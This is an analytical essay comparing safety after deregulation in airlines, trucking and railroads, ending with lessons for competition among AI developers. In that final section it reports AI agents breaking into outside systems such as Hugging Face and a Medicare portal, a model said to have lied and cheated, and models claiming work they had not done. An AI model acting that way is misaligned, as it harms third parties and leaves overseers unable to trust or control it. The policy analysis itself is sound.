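The few direct statistical comparisons favor low-cost carriers, but the clearest one covers US airlines. Flouris and Reyes examined accidents and incidents at US airlines from 2000 to 2004 and found low-cost carriers less prone to both. According to FlightGlobal's *Study highlights superior strategy and organisation*, the sample included the five largest mainline airlines by departures, the four largest low-cost carriers and the four largest regional airlines, and excluded the September 2001 attacks. Flouris and Reyes called the work exploratory. Southwest made far more flights than the other low-cost carriers of the time, so the result may reflect Southwest's own record more than an effect of low fares.

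Brown (2017), in *The Effects of Airline Behavior on Aircraft Accidents*, a paper in a student economics journal, estimated that low-cost carriers had 79 percent fewer accidents. Brown also found that airlines with longer flights had fewer accidents. It is hard to believe that the low-cost business model caused such a large difference, because an otherwise similar traditional airline would then have nearly five times as many accidents, whereas Savage describes similar records among mainstream airlines in the same region.

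Newer aircraft could explain part of such a gap. NLR's *Operation of low-cost airlines*, from the Dutch aerospace institute, repeats an argument from a budget-travel website that most low-cost carriers are young companies with new aircraft, and that flying a single model simplifies maintenance and training. The website had a reason to reassure its readers, but the argument is sensible. At Airbus's rates, the newest jets have 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights and the previous generation about 0.12. Suppose the newest jets make 80 percent of a low-cost carrier's flights and 30 percent of a traditional airline's, and the two are equally careful:

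low-cost carrier: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.056

traditional airline: 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.096

The low-cost carrier would have 42 percent fewer fatal accidents per flight purely because of its fleet. A convincing comparison would have to match airlines by fleet age, region and flight length, but there is little good evidence of that kind outside the United States.

Passengers benefit from a new fleet whatever the airline's reason for buying it. But a regulator can't predict from a good record that comes from new aircraft how safe an airline will be when those aircraft are 20 years old, or how safe a start-up will be if it begins with second-hand ones, as ValuJet did.

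### Europe

The European Union opened its airline market in stages. From 1993 an airline licensed in any member state could set its own fares and fly international routes within the Union, and from 1997 it could also fly domestic routes in other member states. The Union took longer to unify its safety rules. National authorities had been drafting shared standards for years, but each country had to put them into its own law. The Union created the European Aviation Safety Agency in 2002, and common rules for airline operations became binding in 2008. National inspectors still oversee most airlines, and the agency audits their work.

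For about 15 years, European airlines competed in a single market under safety regulators of uneven quality. An airline could have based itself in the most lenient country and flown throughout the rest of the market. If competition generally overwhelmed safety regulation, Europe in these years was a likely place to see this.

Flight Safety Australia's *At what price low cost carriers and safety* (2015) noted that Ryanair and easyJet, the two largest low-cost carriers outside the United States, had never killed or seriously harmed a passenger. Neither had a fatal accident in the following ten years. If Ryanair has made about 15 million flights, an airline with the US fatal accident rate of 2004–2008 (0.18 per million flights) would average 2.7 fatal accidents over that many flights and have a 7 percent chance of having none. At half that rate, the chance of having none would be 26 percent.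 Ryanair is therefore very unlikely to be much more dangerous than American airlines were in that period, but its record cannot show that it is safer than a good traditional airline in Europe.

A Ryanair passenger nearly died in July 2026 when a cabin window broke on a Boeing 737-800 that had just left Thessaloniki, Greece, and the loss of pressure pulled him partly through the opening. Corry (2026) writes in *Ryanair responds to passenger incident on flight FR1879* that the passenger's seat belt and his wife, who held on to his legs, kept him in the aircraft. He left the hospital the next day. Early evidence suggested that debris from the right engine broke the window. Engine debris also broke a window in the 2018 accident that killed a Southwest passenger. The Otago Daily Times reported in *Bird remains found in engine after passenger partially sucked out* that a bird had gone into the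 Ryanair engine. The Greek authorities are leading the investigation, and no evidence so far links the failure to Ryanair's maintenance.

Smaller European low-cost carriers have had fatal crashes. In August 2005, a Boeing 737 flown by the Cypriot airline Helios Airways failed to pressurize after takeoff because a switch was in the wrong position. The pilots did not recognize the problem and lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people aboard. Greek investigators cited the crew's errors as the direct causes, and listed the airline's poor safety culture and years of inadequate oversight by the Cypriot regulator among the underlying causes. Inadequate oversight of some airlines is a foreseeable risk in a single market where the quality of inspection varies between countries.

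The other well-known case, the March 2015 crash of a jet operated by Lufthansa's budget subsidiary Germanwings, is weaker evidence. International Business Times published *Are Low-Cost Airlines Less Safe Than Their Full-Service Counterparts* that month, just after the crash. Investigators found that the co-pilot had deliberately flown the jet into a mountain in France, killing all 150 people aboard. The crash raised serious questions about how airlines and doctors handle mental illness in pilots, but it had nothing to do with cheap maintenance. American accident rates would exclude it as an intentional act.

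### Indonesia

Indonesia is the case that critics of deregulation would choose. The government began licensing new airlines freely around 2000, and domestic traffic grew several times over by 2006. Many of the new companies flew old jets that airlines elsewhere had retired. Four jet crashes in 28 months then killed 297 people:

| Crash | Kind of airline | Deaths | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
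| Lion Air, Surakarta, November 2004 | Low-cost carrier, flying since 2000 | 25 | The jet slid off the end of a wet runway |
| Mandala, Medan, September 2005 | Private airline founded in 1969 | 149, including 49 on the ground | The crew tried to take off without extending the flaps |
| Adam Air, off Sulawesi, January 2007 | Low-cost carrier, flying since 2003 | 102 | The pilots lost control while dealing with a faulty navigation system |
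| Garuda, Yogyakarta, March 2007 | State-owned traditional airline | 21 | The captain landed far too fast and ignored repeated warnings |

Adam Air comes closest to what Nance predicted. In the three months before the crash, its mechanics had logged 154 defects related to the aircraft's navigation system without fixing the problem, and the airline had not trained its pilots to handle such a failure. The government revoked its certificate in 2008.

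But the low-cost model cannot explain the whole series, since two of the four airlines were much older than the reform. When the government graded its airlines for safety in March 2007, none, including Garuda, reached the top level. That suggests a cause the airlines had in common, such as their regulator, their airports or the supply of trained staff in a country where flying had grown fast.

Foreign regulators blamed weak government oversight. In April 2007 the FAA downgraded its rating of Indonesia's oversight. In July the European Union banned all 51 Indonesian airlines because, it said, the country's authority could not supervise them properly. None of them had scheduled flights to Europe at the time, so they lost little traffic directly, but the ban embarrassed the government and warned foreign travelers and insurers.

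The European Union lifted the ban in stages. Garuda, Mandala and two charter companies came off the list in 2009, Indonesia AirAsia and Batavia Air in 2010, and Lion Air and two others in 2016. The remaining airlines followed in June 2018. Indonesia had passed a new aviation law in 2009, but its overall safety oversight improved much later than its best airlines did. In ICAO's audits, which check whether a country has the necessary laws, inspectors and procedures, Indonesia met about 45 percent of the requirements in 2014 and about 80 percent in 2017.

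Four months after the ban ended, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft was less than three months old. Investigators found that a flight-control system, which Boeing had designed to act on a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. A repair station in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and Lion Air had let the jet keep flying after a similar emergency the day before. The crash is weak evidence that the Union lifted the ban too early, because the main defect came from an American manufacturer supervised by the FAA. It also shows that airlines cannot rely on new aircraft alone for safety.

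Flying in Indonesia became safer. Three jet crashes killed more than 20 people each between March 2007 and March 2021, compared with four in the 28 months up to March 2007, even though domestic airlines were carrying about three times as many passengers by 2018 as in 2006. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the count starts at the beginning of a cluster, and there were no other jet crashes on that scale from 2001 to 2004. Competition continued throughout, so Indonesia improved its record without bringing back control of entry.

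### South Korea

South Korea's low-cost carriers started flying in the mid-2000s and had no fatal crash until December 29, 2024. The country's earlier disasters involved its traditional airlines. A Korean Air jet crashed on Guam in 1997, killing 228 people, and an Asiana jet crashed at San Francisco in 2013, killing three. Khadivar and colleagues attribute the Asiana crash partly to inadequate pilot training.

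In 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 encountered a flock of birds while approaching Muan, in southwestern South Korea. The crew broke off the landing, turned back and landed with the landing gear up. The jet slid off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure holding the localizer, a set of antennas that guides landing aircraft. All but two of the 181 people aboard died. IATA (2025) counted 244 deaths aboard airliners worldwide that year, nearly three-quarters of them in this crash.

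95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials*, an Associated Press report from August 2026, reports that investigators found traces of birds in the engines. Both flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the crash, which makes it hard to reconstruct what the crew did. In 2025 the accident board planned to announce that birds had damaged both engines and that the pilots had shut down the less damaged one. It called off the announcement after victims' families objected. The board has still not announced a formal cause.

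Many experts also blame the concrete, because structures near a runway should break when an aircraft hits them. After the crash, ministry officials said the localizers met domestic and international rules. Police say this was untrue. They want seven officials charged with falsifying documents and are investigating nearly 70 other people. Searchers were still finding parts of the aircraft almost two years later, and recovered 62.1 kilograms of wreckage when they searched the mound again, according to 이 (2026), in *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습*.

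Critics of low-cost airlines have pointed to Jeju Air's heavy use of its aircraft, which each flew about 418 hours a month in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 355 at Korean Air. Investigators have not linked this to the crash. Hitting birds and concrete would have been just as dangerous for a traditional airline's jet. If the crew did shut down the wrong engine, the board would need to examine Jeju Air's training before anyone could blame the mistake on the company's low costs.

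The government nevertheless tightened its oversight of the airlines. In January 2025 it inspected all 101 Boeing 737-800s in Korean fleets, most of which belonged to low-cost carriers. That April it announced that airlines would have to allow more time for maintenance between flights, and that an airline with a fatal accident would get no new international route rights for a year. The second measure uses economic regulation as a safety penalty. In Savage's terms, it raises D, the cost of a crash to the airline. It would hurt a fast-growing low-cost carrier most.

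Inspection has changed less. The Korean newspaper report *제주항공 참사 이듬해에도 증원 ‘0’…항공안전감독관 4년간 제자리* (이데일리, 2026) found that the ministry had added no safety inspector posts by the end of the year after the crash. The ministry had issued more than 2,200 corrective orders and recommendations to Korean airlines since 2022, but it was hard to verify whether the airlines had fixed the problems on time. American auditors have made the same complaint about the FAA for decades.

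### Oversight, income and airports

Economists have compared countries, but their studies only partly separate these three influences. In *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry*, Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) tested whether a country's legal and economic conditions affect its airlines' accident rates. Pérez-Granja and colleagues report that both affected accident rates, and that accidents did not change significantly after deregulation. This extends the American finding to 26 countries, though again a modest effect could have gone undetected.

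Khadivar and colleagues studied a larger sample of 372 airlines and found fewer accidents where laws were stricter, enforcement was stronger and air transport infrastructure was better. They compared each airline with itself over time, which controls for things that never change, such as mountains. But a country that is getting richer usually improves its courts, inspectors and runways at the same time. Their measures of law and corruption also describe the country in general, not its aviation authority. They also left out accidents caused by crime or wildlife, which excludes the Germanwings crash and might exclude one like Jeju Air's, where the airport probably mattered as much as the bird strike.

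Savage's model suggests a cleaner test. The risk of a crash on a given flight is

risk = α × (1 − S)

where 1 − S is the airline's own risk on an average route, and α is the danger of the particular route, such as difficult terrain or a badly equipped airport. An airline with a risk of 1 in 10 million on an average route has a risk of 4 in 10 million where α is 4. If two airlines fly the same route, α is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, so any remaining difference comes from the airlines. In Indonesia, Garuda and the new airlines shared many routes and all had poor records, which suggests that the business model mattered less than what they shared. It cannot separate a weak regulator from bad airports, since both affect every airline in the country.

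Individual cases are a little more helpful in separating the effects of oversight from those of wealth. Cyprus was a fairly rich country with modern airports when Helios crashed, so poverty and poor infrastructure cannot explain the problems investigators found with its regulator. South Korea is also rich, and in its worst crash in 27 years the aircraft hit a structure that South Korean officials had allegedly misdescribed. In Indonesia, ICAO's oversight score rose by about 35 percentage points in three years, much faster than the country could have grown rich. If accident rates in other countries fell soon after similar increases, but did not fall in countries that grew richer without them, that would be much better evidence for the effect of oversight than any comparison of rich and poor countries.

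## What happened to safety in trucking and on the railroads after 1980

Congress ended most economic regulation of trucking in July 1980 and of railroads that October, but kept the safety regulators for both. Trucking allows a sharper statistical test than aviation because truck crashes are common. Tractor-trailers alone had roughly 3,000 fatal crashes a year from 2016 to 2021, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). At that rate, about a year of data on each side of the change would be enough to detect a 10 percent rise. Attributing any change to deregulation is harder, because cars, roads and drinking habits changed over the same years.

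Anyone who can finance a truck can haul freight on public roads, while a freight railroad usually has to own and maintain its track and competes with few other railroads. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) controlled rates and entry in both industries. *What a Difference a Quarter-Century Makes* (Freund 2019) explains that a 1935 law also put the ICC in charge of truck safety, and that Congress moved this responsibility to the new Department of Transportation in 1966. The department's Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has had authority over all areas of railroad safety since 1970.

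### Trucking under the Motor Carrier Act

Before 1980 the ICC let few new firms into trucking, and truckers agreed on their rates through cartels called rate bureaus. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened the industry to new firms, let firms change their rates by up to 15 percent without challenge, and lifted most limits on routes and cargo. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* cites a count showing that the number of firms with ICC authority rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 36,948 in 1986. Moses and Savage collected figures showing that the average operating margin of the 20 largest firms fell from 6 percent in 1980 to 3.6 percent in 1985. Real wages, which had risen by half a percent a year in the 1970s, fell by 3 percent a year.

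The rate of fatal truck accidents fell about 15 percent, from 0.064 per million truck miles in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85. If competition reduces safety, the rate should have risen. Accidents with property damage fell further, though trucking firms report those themselves and probably leave some out.

Highway travel was getting safer anyway, so the fall alone doesn't show that deregulation was harmless. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, allowed for three effects: the pressure of lower rates on safety spending, the end of limits on routes, and changes in how far firms drove. They concluded that deregulation had not made the highways more dangerous and may have made them safer. Traynor had also found lower accident rates in California after deregulation, but Alexander cautions that this may not hold nationally. National figures for 1970 to 2001 show no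 significant harm from the Act after accounting for alcohol consumption, unemployment and rail traffic.

Economic regulation had itself been dangerous, partly because it restricted routes. ICC certificates often required trucks to pass through particular "gateway" cities, even if a better road went elsewhere. Once firms could choose their routes, they moved traffic to the interstate highways. Rural roads other than interstates had 54 percent of truck deaths but only 37 percent of truck travel, which made them about twice as deadly per mile as all other roads combined. Moving a tenth of the truck travel on these rural roads to the other roads would have cut truck deaths by nearly 3 percent.

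New safety laws can't explain the early improvement, because most of them came later. In 1986 Congress passed a law to stop truckers from holding licenses in several states, a practice that had let bad drivers spread out their violations, but the law took full effect only in 1992. Extra money for an almost tenfold increase in roadside inspections also came in 1986, and federal drug testing of truck drivers began at the end of the 1980s. But these measures make it hard to credit or blame deregulation for changes in truck safety in the 1990s.

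The government also expanded its inspections of trucking companies in 1986. Many parts of those inspections were unrelated to a firm's safety performance. Firms that failed an inspection and were later inspected again improved a great deal, but they were too few to change the industry's accident rate.

### Young and struggling trucking firms

Overall crash rates could fall even though new trucking firms had more accidents per mile than older ones. Corsi and Fanara, whose work Moses and Savage summarize, found that firms founded in 1985 had 0.246 accidents per million miles that year, against 0.167 for firms founded in 1980–81. They interpreted the difference as firms learning from experience. Some of it may instead reflect survival, since a firm that crashes often in its first year is less likely to reach its fifth. Corsi and Fanara also found no significant link between the new firms' accidents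 and the kinds of violations expected to cause them.

New firms tend to be small, so their 47 percent higher accident rate would have a limited effect on the industry's overall rate. If first-year firms drove 5 percent of all truck miles, for example, they would raise the overall rate by a little over 2 percent. The effect should also have faded after the first rush of new firms, as first-year firms became a smaller share of the industry.

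Trucking safety was also related to firms' finances. One study found that a 10 percent improvement in a trucking firm's return on investment was associated with 3 percent fewer accidents, although Moses and Savage thought its statistics had weaknesses. Another found that firms close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety. Ryley and Belzer (2024), in *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*, report that a 1991 GAO study for Congress found the highest accident rates among the financially weakest firms, a conclusion the Department of Transportation rejected. These results resemble Rose's for small and mid-size airlines.

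The evidence on whether a trucking firm's size affects its safety is weaker. Larger firms seemed to have safer drivers in two of three data sets, but the pattern was uneven. The trade magazine Land Line interpreted later figures as suggesting that smaller carriers tend to be safer.

Truck drivers, like airline pilots, said that economic pressure made them work less safely. But a 1970 survey, taken when the ICC still controlled rates, had reported much the same.

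### Whether low pay causes crashes

Michael Belzer, an economist at Wayne State University, argues that competition harms safety mainly through drivers' pay. Most long-distance drivers earn a rate per mile and often little or nothing for waiting and loading. A low rate encourages drivers to speed and work long hours, and it pushes capable people into other jobs.

*Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002) tested the link between drivers' pay and crashes in three ways. Across more than 100 trucking firms, 10 percent higher total compensation was associated with 9.2 percent fewer crashes. In a survey of drivers, 10 percent higher pay per mile lowered the estimated chance of a crash in a year from 13.8 to 10.9 percent, although the model as a whole was not statistically significant. The most detailed evidence came from J.B. Hunt, a very large trucking firm that raised its drivers'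 pay by an average of 39 percent in February 1997.

Crashes at Hunt fell by half and severe crashes by three-quarters, according to Belzer's before-and-after figures, reported in Land Line. The researchers had monthly records on 11,540 drivers over two 13-month periods. At the mean, a driver whose base pay was 10 percent higher had a 34 percent lower risk of a crash. For a driver who got a raise while at Hunt, each 10 percent increase in pay went with a 6 percent lower risk.

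Drivers who got a raise received 38 percent on average. If each 10 percent raise cuts crashes by 6 percent, that would cut their crashes by a little over a fifth, well short of half. Most of the remaining drop must have come from a change in who was driving or from other changes Hunt made. The average age of its drivers rose from 38.0 to 41.6. Hunt also promised to get drivers home within two weeks of a request, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *J.B. Hunt Pay Package Reduces Driver Turnover* (2000) mentions new safety incentives in the same package. Drivers' average monthly mileage rose slightly, from 9,155 to 9,190, so less driving does not explain the drop in crashes.

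Whether higher pay attracts safer drivers or makes the same drivers more careful matters a good deal for policy, though Belzer and colleagues suggest it may not. If Hunt hired careful drivers away from its rivals, the rivals were left with less careful ones, and the highways as a whole may have been no safer. Raising pay across the industry would help only if it kept careful people in trucking or changed how drivers behaved. *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006) offers some evidence of a change in behavior. After allowing for experience, drivers who worked at Hunt under both pay scales crashed less under the higher one, but they also got the other benefits of the package.

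The National Academies point out that the cause may run the other way, because experienced drivers with good records can command better pay.

The 1980s provide a rough check on the size of pay's effect on crashes. A fall of 3 percent a year for five years leaves real wages 14 percent lower. That should have raised crashes by about 15 percent if the comparison across firms held for the whole industry, or by about two-thirds if the estimate for base pay at Hunt did. The fatal accident rate fell instead. Lower pay could still have raised the rate by 15 percent if other improvements would have cut it by more than a quarter had wages not fallen, but an increase of two-thirds is very hard to believe.

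Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* (2026) describes a study of more than 40,000 trucking firms, in which the link between higher pay and fewer crashes weakened when jobs were scarce or firms faced higher costs. The weaker link when jobs are scarce would be expected if pay works largely by attracting better drivers, because firms can hire good drivers for less when those drivers have few other options.

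### How the railroads recovered

Before 1980 the railroads were in the condition Nance feared for the airlines, but competition among railroads was not the cause. The ICC held back their rate increases and made them keep running unprofitable lines, while they lost traffic to trucks. *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* reports nine bankrupt railroads and an average return on investment of 2 percent in the 1970s.

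The railroads saved money by putting off track repairs. Savage (1998) reports in *The Economics of Railroad Safety* that the number of accidents per ton-mile caused by track defects doubled between 1966 and 1974. Devra Golbe, who found no link between profits and accidents at airlines, found a strong one at railroads. Among 90 railroads in 1963–67, those losing money had accident rates two-thirds higher than the profitable ones.

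The Staggers Act let railroads set most of their own rates, sign private contracts with shippers and drop unprofitable lines more easily. The Cato Institute's *Railroad Performance Under Staggers Act* notes that Congress made a financially stable industry an explicit goal, and that shippers can still challenge some rates. Returns rose to about 7 percent, and railroads invested $364 billion in track and equipment between 1980 and 2002. Collisions and derailments per train mile peaked in 1979 and fell to about a quarter of the 1970s level by the mid-1990s.

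### Sorting out the causes on the railroads

Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin make the strongest claim for deregulation. They attribute about 89 percent of the fall in the major freight railroads' accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the Staggers Act, and little of the fall after 1980 to safety rules. The Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors lighter regulation, summarizes their work in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* and adds that economic regulation had discouraged maintenance and new technology.

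The figure of 89 percent is probably too high. Ellig and McLaughlin measured safety regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the federal rules, which doesn't capture how many inspectors the FRA had to enforce them. Savage found that the FRA wrote its track standards in the early 1970s but greatly increased its track inspections only after 1978, when accidents from bad track also began to fall. Railroads' capital spending did not rise sharply until 1982. So the improvement began before the Staggers Act and the money it brought in. After that, spending and inspections rose together so closely that Savage doubted anyone could separate their effects.

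Railroads also did less switching, the sorting of cars in yards. It fell from about 30 percent of train miles to 13 percent. Most collisions and derailments happen in yards and sidings, so this change would have cut the accident rate by between a quarter and two-fifths, depending on whether Savage's figure for the yards' share of accidents applies to the 1990s or the 1970s. Deregulation deserves part of the credit because it helped railroads merge and run long trains straight from one customer to another.

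Getting rid of poor track explains much less. Large railroads sold many run-down branch lines to small companies, which had 8.8 derailments per million train miles in 1994–96, compared with 2.4 on the largest railroads. In a study of major railroads alone, each such sale would look like an improvement in safety. But small railroads ran only 3.2 percent of train miles, and adding their figures to those of the largest railroads raises the derailment rate by less than a tenth.

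These small companies contrast with ValuJet. Over half of the independent railroads had started since 1985, yet their share of deaths was close to their share of traffic. Their trains were slow, and many of their managers had lost jobs at the big railroads. The big railroads also depended on them to reach customers, and could refuse to accept their cars if the maintenance was bad, which passengers choosing an airline have neither the knowledge nor the power to do.

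### Lean railroads and East Palestine

Critics now worry less about railroads being short of money than about profitable ones cutting costs to please shareholders. Savage describes an early case, in which Union Pacific grew by 80 percent through mergers in the mid-1990s and then cut the number of dispatchers and supervisors. Accidents and delays rose quickly, and shippers and the government demanded changes.

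Since the 2010s most large US railroads have adopted "precision scheduled railroading", which means running fewer, longer trains with fewer workers and less spare equipment. Unions argue that it leaves inspectors too little time for each car. On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train of about 150 cars derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, and caught fire. Nobody died in the derailment, but officials evacuated residents, and three days later crews deliberately burned vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, from five tank cars.

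The NTSB traced the accident to an overheated wheel bearing that trackside detectors did not flag in time for the crew to stop safely. It did not list job cuts or train length among the causes, so the accident is weak evidence against lean operation. It is better evidence of a regulatory gap, because no federal rule required such detectors or set the temperature at which a crew had to stop.

The East Palestine derailment also shows a limit of the market discipline that worked on Union Pacific. Shippers complained about Union Pacific because their freight was late, but the people who had to leave their homes in Ohio were not Norfolk Southern's customers and had no business to take elsewhere.

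### Why the two industries went different ways

| | Trucking | Railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors after 1980 | Number of firms doubled in six years | Large railroads merged, and small ones took over branch lines |
| Profits | Largest firms' margin fell from 6% to 3.6% | Return on investment rose from 2% to 7% |
| Who maintains the route | Government | The railroad |
| Accident rate | Fatal accidents down about 15% by 1983–85 | Collisions and derailments down about three-quarters by the mid-1990s |

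The Staggers Act let existing railroads charge some customers what they would pay and stop serving others at a loss. It did not bring in many new competitors, so the railroads' record is little evidence that competition improves safety. The railroads used the money to repair their track, which was in their interest because a derailment wrecks a railroad's own trains and blocks its own line. Their history supports the critics' belief that transport companies become dangerous when they are short of money, but it also shows that economic regulation can cause the shortage.

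Trucking is the better test of competition, and a severe one, because firms multiplied, margins shrank, pay fell, and most of the people at risk were strangers to the firms. In recent years, tractor-trailer crashes have killed about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles annually. The Motor Carrier Act set the minimum insurance for ordinary freight at $750,000, which was unchanged four decades later. Ryley and Belzer estimate that the average fatal truck crash costs more than $5.6 million in 2023 dollars, so a firm with few assets can leave others to bear most of the cost.

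The fatal accident rate in trucking fell in the early 1980s, when it should have risen if competition by itself made transport much more dangerous. Studies of individual firms support the narrower claim that new and nearly bankrupt trucking firms have higher crash rates than others. Open entry produces more of both, so inspectors have a reason to check those firms first.

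## What the airline record suggests about competition among AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete hard to release the next one first. Airlines have competed just as hard since 1978 while flying became far safer, which gives some reason for optimism about AI. But the airlines already had a safety regulator, an independent accident investigator and binding minimum rules when that competition began. AI developers have had much less of all three, so competition among them may not turn out as safely.

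Both are right about the airlines, but the 1978 Act removed federal control over prices and over which companies could compete, and no American agency has ever had that control over AI models. People who want to deregulate AI usually want to remove safety rules or prevent new ones, whereas Congress kept the airlines' safety rules. The airline record therefore shows that an industry can be both competitive and safe under safety regulation, but it is not evidence that an industry stays safe without such regulation.

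### Three writers on aviation and racing

In 2020 Will Hunt studied whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI recklessly. According to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little sign of a race to the bottom. Companies used AI to predict maintenance needs and plan routes but did not let it control the aircraft, and military aviation was even more cautious. Thin profit margins created a temptation to cut corners, but certification took a long time, mistakes were very expensive, and companies hesitated to sell the riskier systems until regulators had set standards for them.

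Hunt studied companies that need a regulator's approval before their equipment can fly, so the finding supports pessimism about competition among AI developers at least as much as optimism. It also predates the chatbots that set off the current race.

Hunt also noticed a custom against competing on safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, an article first published in The Conversation, James Higgins (2025) says AI developers should adopt this custom. He teaches aviation at the University of North Dakota and is not the Higgins who compared new and established airlines in the 1980s. He credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labor and government groups formed in 1997. Its members decided early on that airlines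 would share safety data and not compete on safety. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights and anonymous reports that cannot be used to punish the sender. They might notice before anyone crashes, for example, that pilots are approaching a runway too fast.

Higgins proposes a similar body for AI, and a button on every AI product that would send reports of unsafe output to both that body and the company. The timing fits his account, since fatal airline accidents became much rarer after 1997, though better aircraft and equipment also contributed. But the FAA could already ground the airlines that shared their data. An AI developer that kept an embarrassing report from a voluntary body would risk much less. The button also works only if a user recognizes the problem, and an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, may have nobody watching it.

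Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) against removing safeguards to win an AI race between countries. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds versions of it in Washington and Beijing. It depends on the assumptions that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow developers down badly, and that the lead makes a country safer overall. Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

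That is a good reason to doubt that any lead is worth much. But rivals who are nearly level also gain the most from moving slightly faster, because saving a few weeks on testing can decide which of them is ahead. The same figure may therefore make cutting corners more tempting for a company, even though it makes doing so look pointless for a country.

Abiri answers the second assumption by arguing that good rules often help innovation, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. The evidence from aviation is less encouraging. Hunt cites slow certification as one reason for the slow spread of automation, and it is hardest on companies short of cash. Airlines grew enormously under strict safety rules, so such rules need not prevent growth, but they do delay new technology. Someone who wants them for AI should probably accept that delay.

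### Where the industries differ

| | Airlines | Developers of leading AI models | Reading it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | DOT and the FAA approve an airline before its first flight | No US law requires approval before training or release | Hopeful |
| Accidents | Public, legally defined and easy to compare with the number of flights | No agreed definition, and no agreed unit of use | Hopeful |
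| Who is hurt | Mostly passengers and crew | Often people who are not customers | Hopeful |
| Pace of change | An aircraft model flies for decades | New versions arrive within weeks or months | Both |
| Insurance | Compulsory, with a long record of losses | Very few past losses to set a price by | Hopeful |
| Worst single failure | Usually hundreds of deaths | Possibly far more | Hopeful |
| What competition makes scarce | Mainly money | Mainly time | Gloomy |
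| What customers can check | Almost nothing about maintenance | Some of a model's behavior | Gloomy |

The possibility of a catastrophe is the strongest objection to the hopeful reading of the airline record. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in more than 89,000 aircraft accidents since powered flight began, or roughly two deaths per accident. Investigators could learn from each accident and apply the lesson before the next. If an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control, the first serious accident might be too large to learn from like this. People disagree about how likely that is, and airline statistics cannot settle the question.

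AI incidents are harder to count than airline accidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) records a developer's decision to stop work on a dangerous model as an "incident or hazard". An airline's accident count, by contrast, does not rise when the airline grounds a suspect aircraft. AI also has no close equivalent of a flight to use as the denominator in an accident rate. A one-line answer and a week of unsupervised work are both uses of a model, but they do not carry the same risk.

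AI resembles trucking more than flying in who bears the harm, because most people who die in truck crashes are outside the truck. If a rival's AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company cannot respond by switching developers, because it is not the developer's customer. Insurance might make the developer pay, but insurers would have to guess what premium to charge.

AI models change much faster than jets did. In 1996 FAA inspectors were still examining the same main types of jet as in 1978. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned its successor for October. An evaluator with a few weeks per model will miss problems. But a developer can replace a faulty model within weeks, provided nobody else has a copy, while airlines needed decades to replace their older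 jets.

The last two rows of the table give some grounds for hope. Nance's argument was about airlines that ran out of money and put off repairs. The leading AI developers mostly face schedule pressure, so the evidence about poor airlines may not apply to them. Their customers can also see some faults. A passenger can't tell whether a mechanic greased the tail, but a business soon notices if a model keeps claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Customers will do much less to discourage faults that hurt only outsiders or that appear once in a million uses.

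### Whether developers slowed down in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out for a week, and that OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks, watched its agents more closely and isolated its test environments better. TechSpot describes OpenAI as one of several companies whose agents had hacked other organizations. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

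An airline always knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, and it must notify the NTSB immediately. Information Age reported that Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. If developers can miss their own incidents, a company that monitors its agents well will seem to have more incidents than one that monitors them poorly. The FAA had a similar problem when its count of near collisions depended on whether pilots were willing to report them.

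The break-ins also complicate the idea of licensing. An airline's certificate protects the public because the danger begins when the airline starts flying passengers. Some of these agents did damage during testing, so a regulator that checked only finished models would have checked them too late to prevent it.

OpenAI was already slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under its own rules, this meant more testing and a pause in any internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI paused more work, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

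A simple theory of racing predicts that neither company will slow down unless the other does, but OpenAI slowed down anyway. It had other reasons to be careful, since Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that refused to slow down, and both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. Its decision therefore does not prove that market competition is harmless, just as an airline would not prove it by grounding its fleet the week after a senator threatened it.

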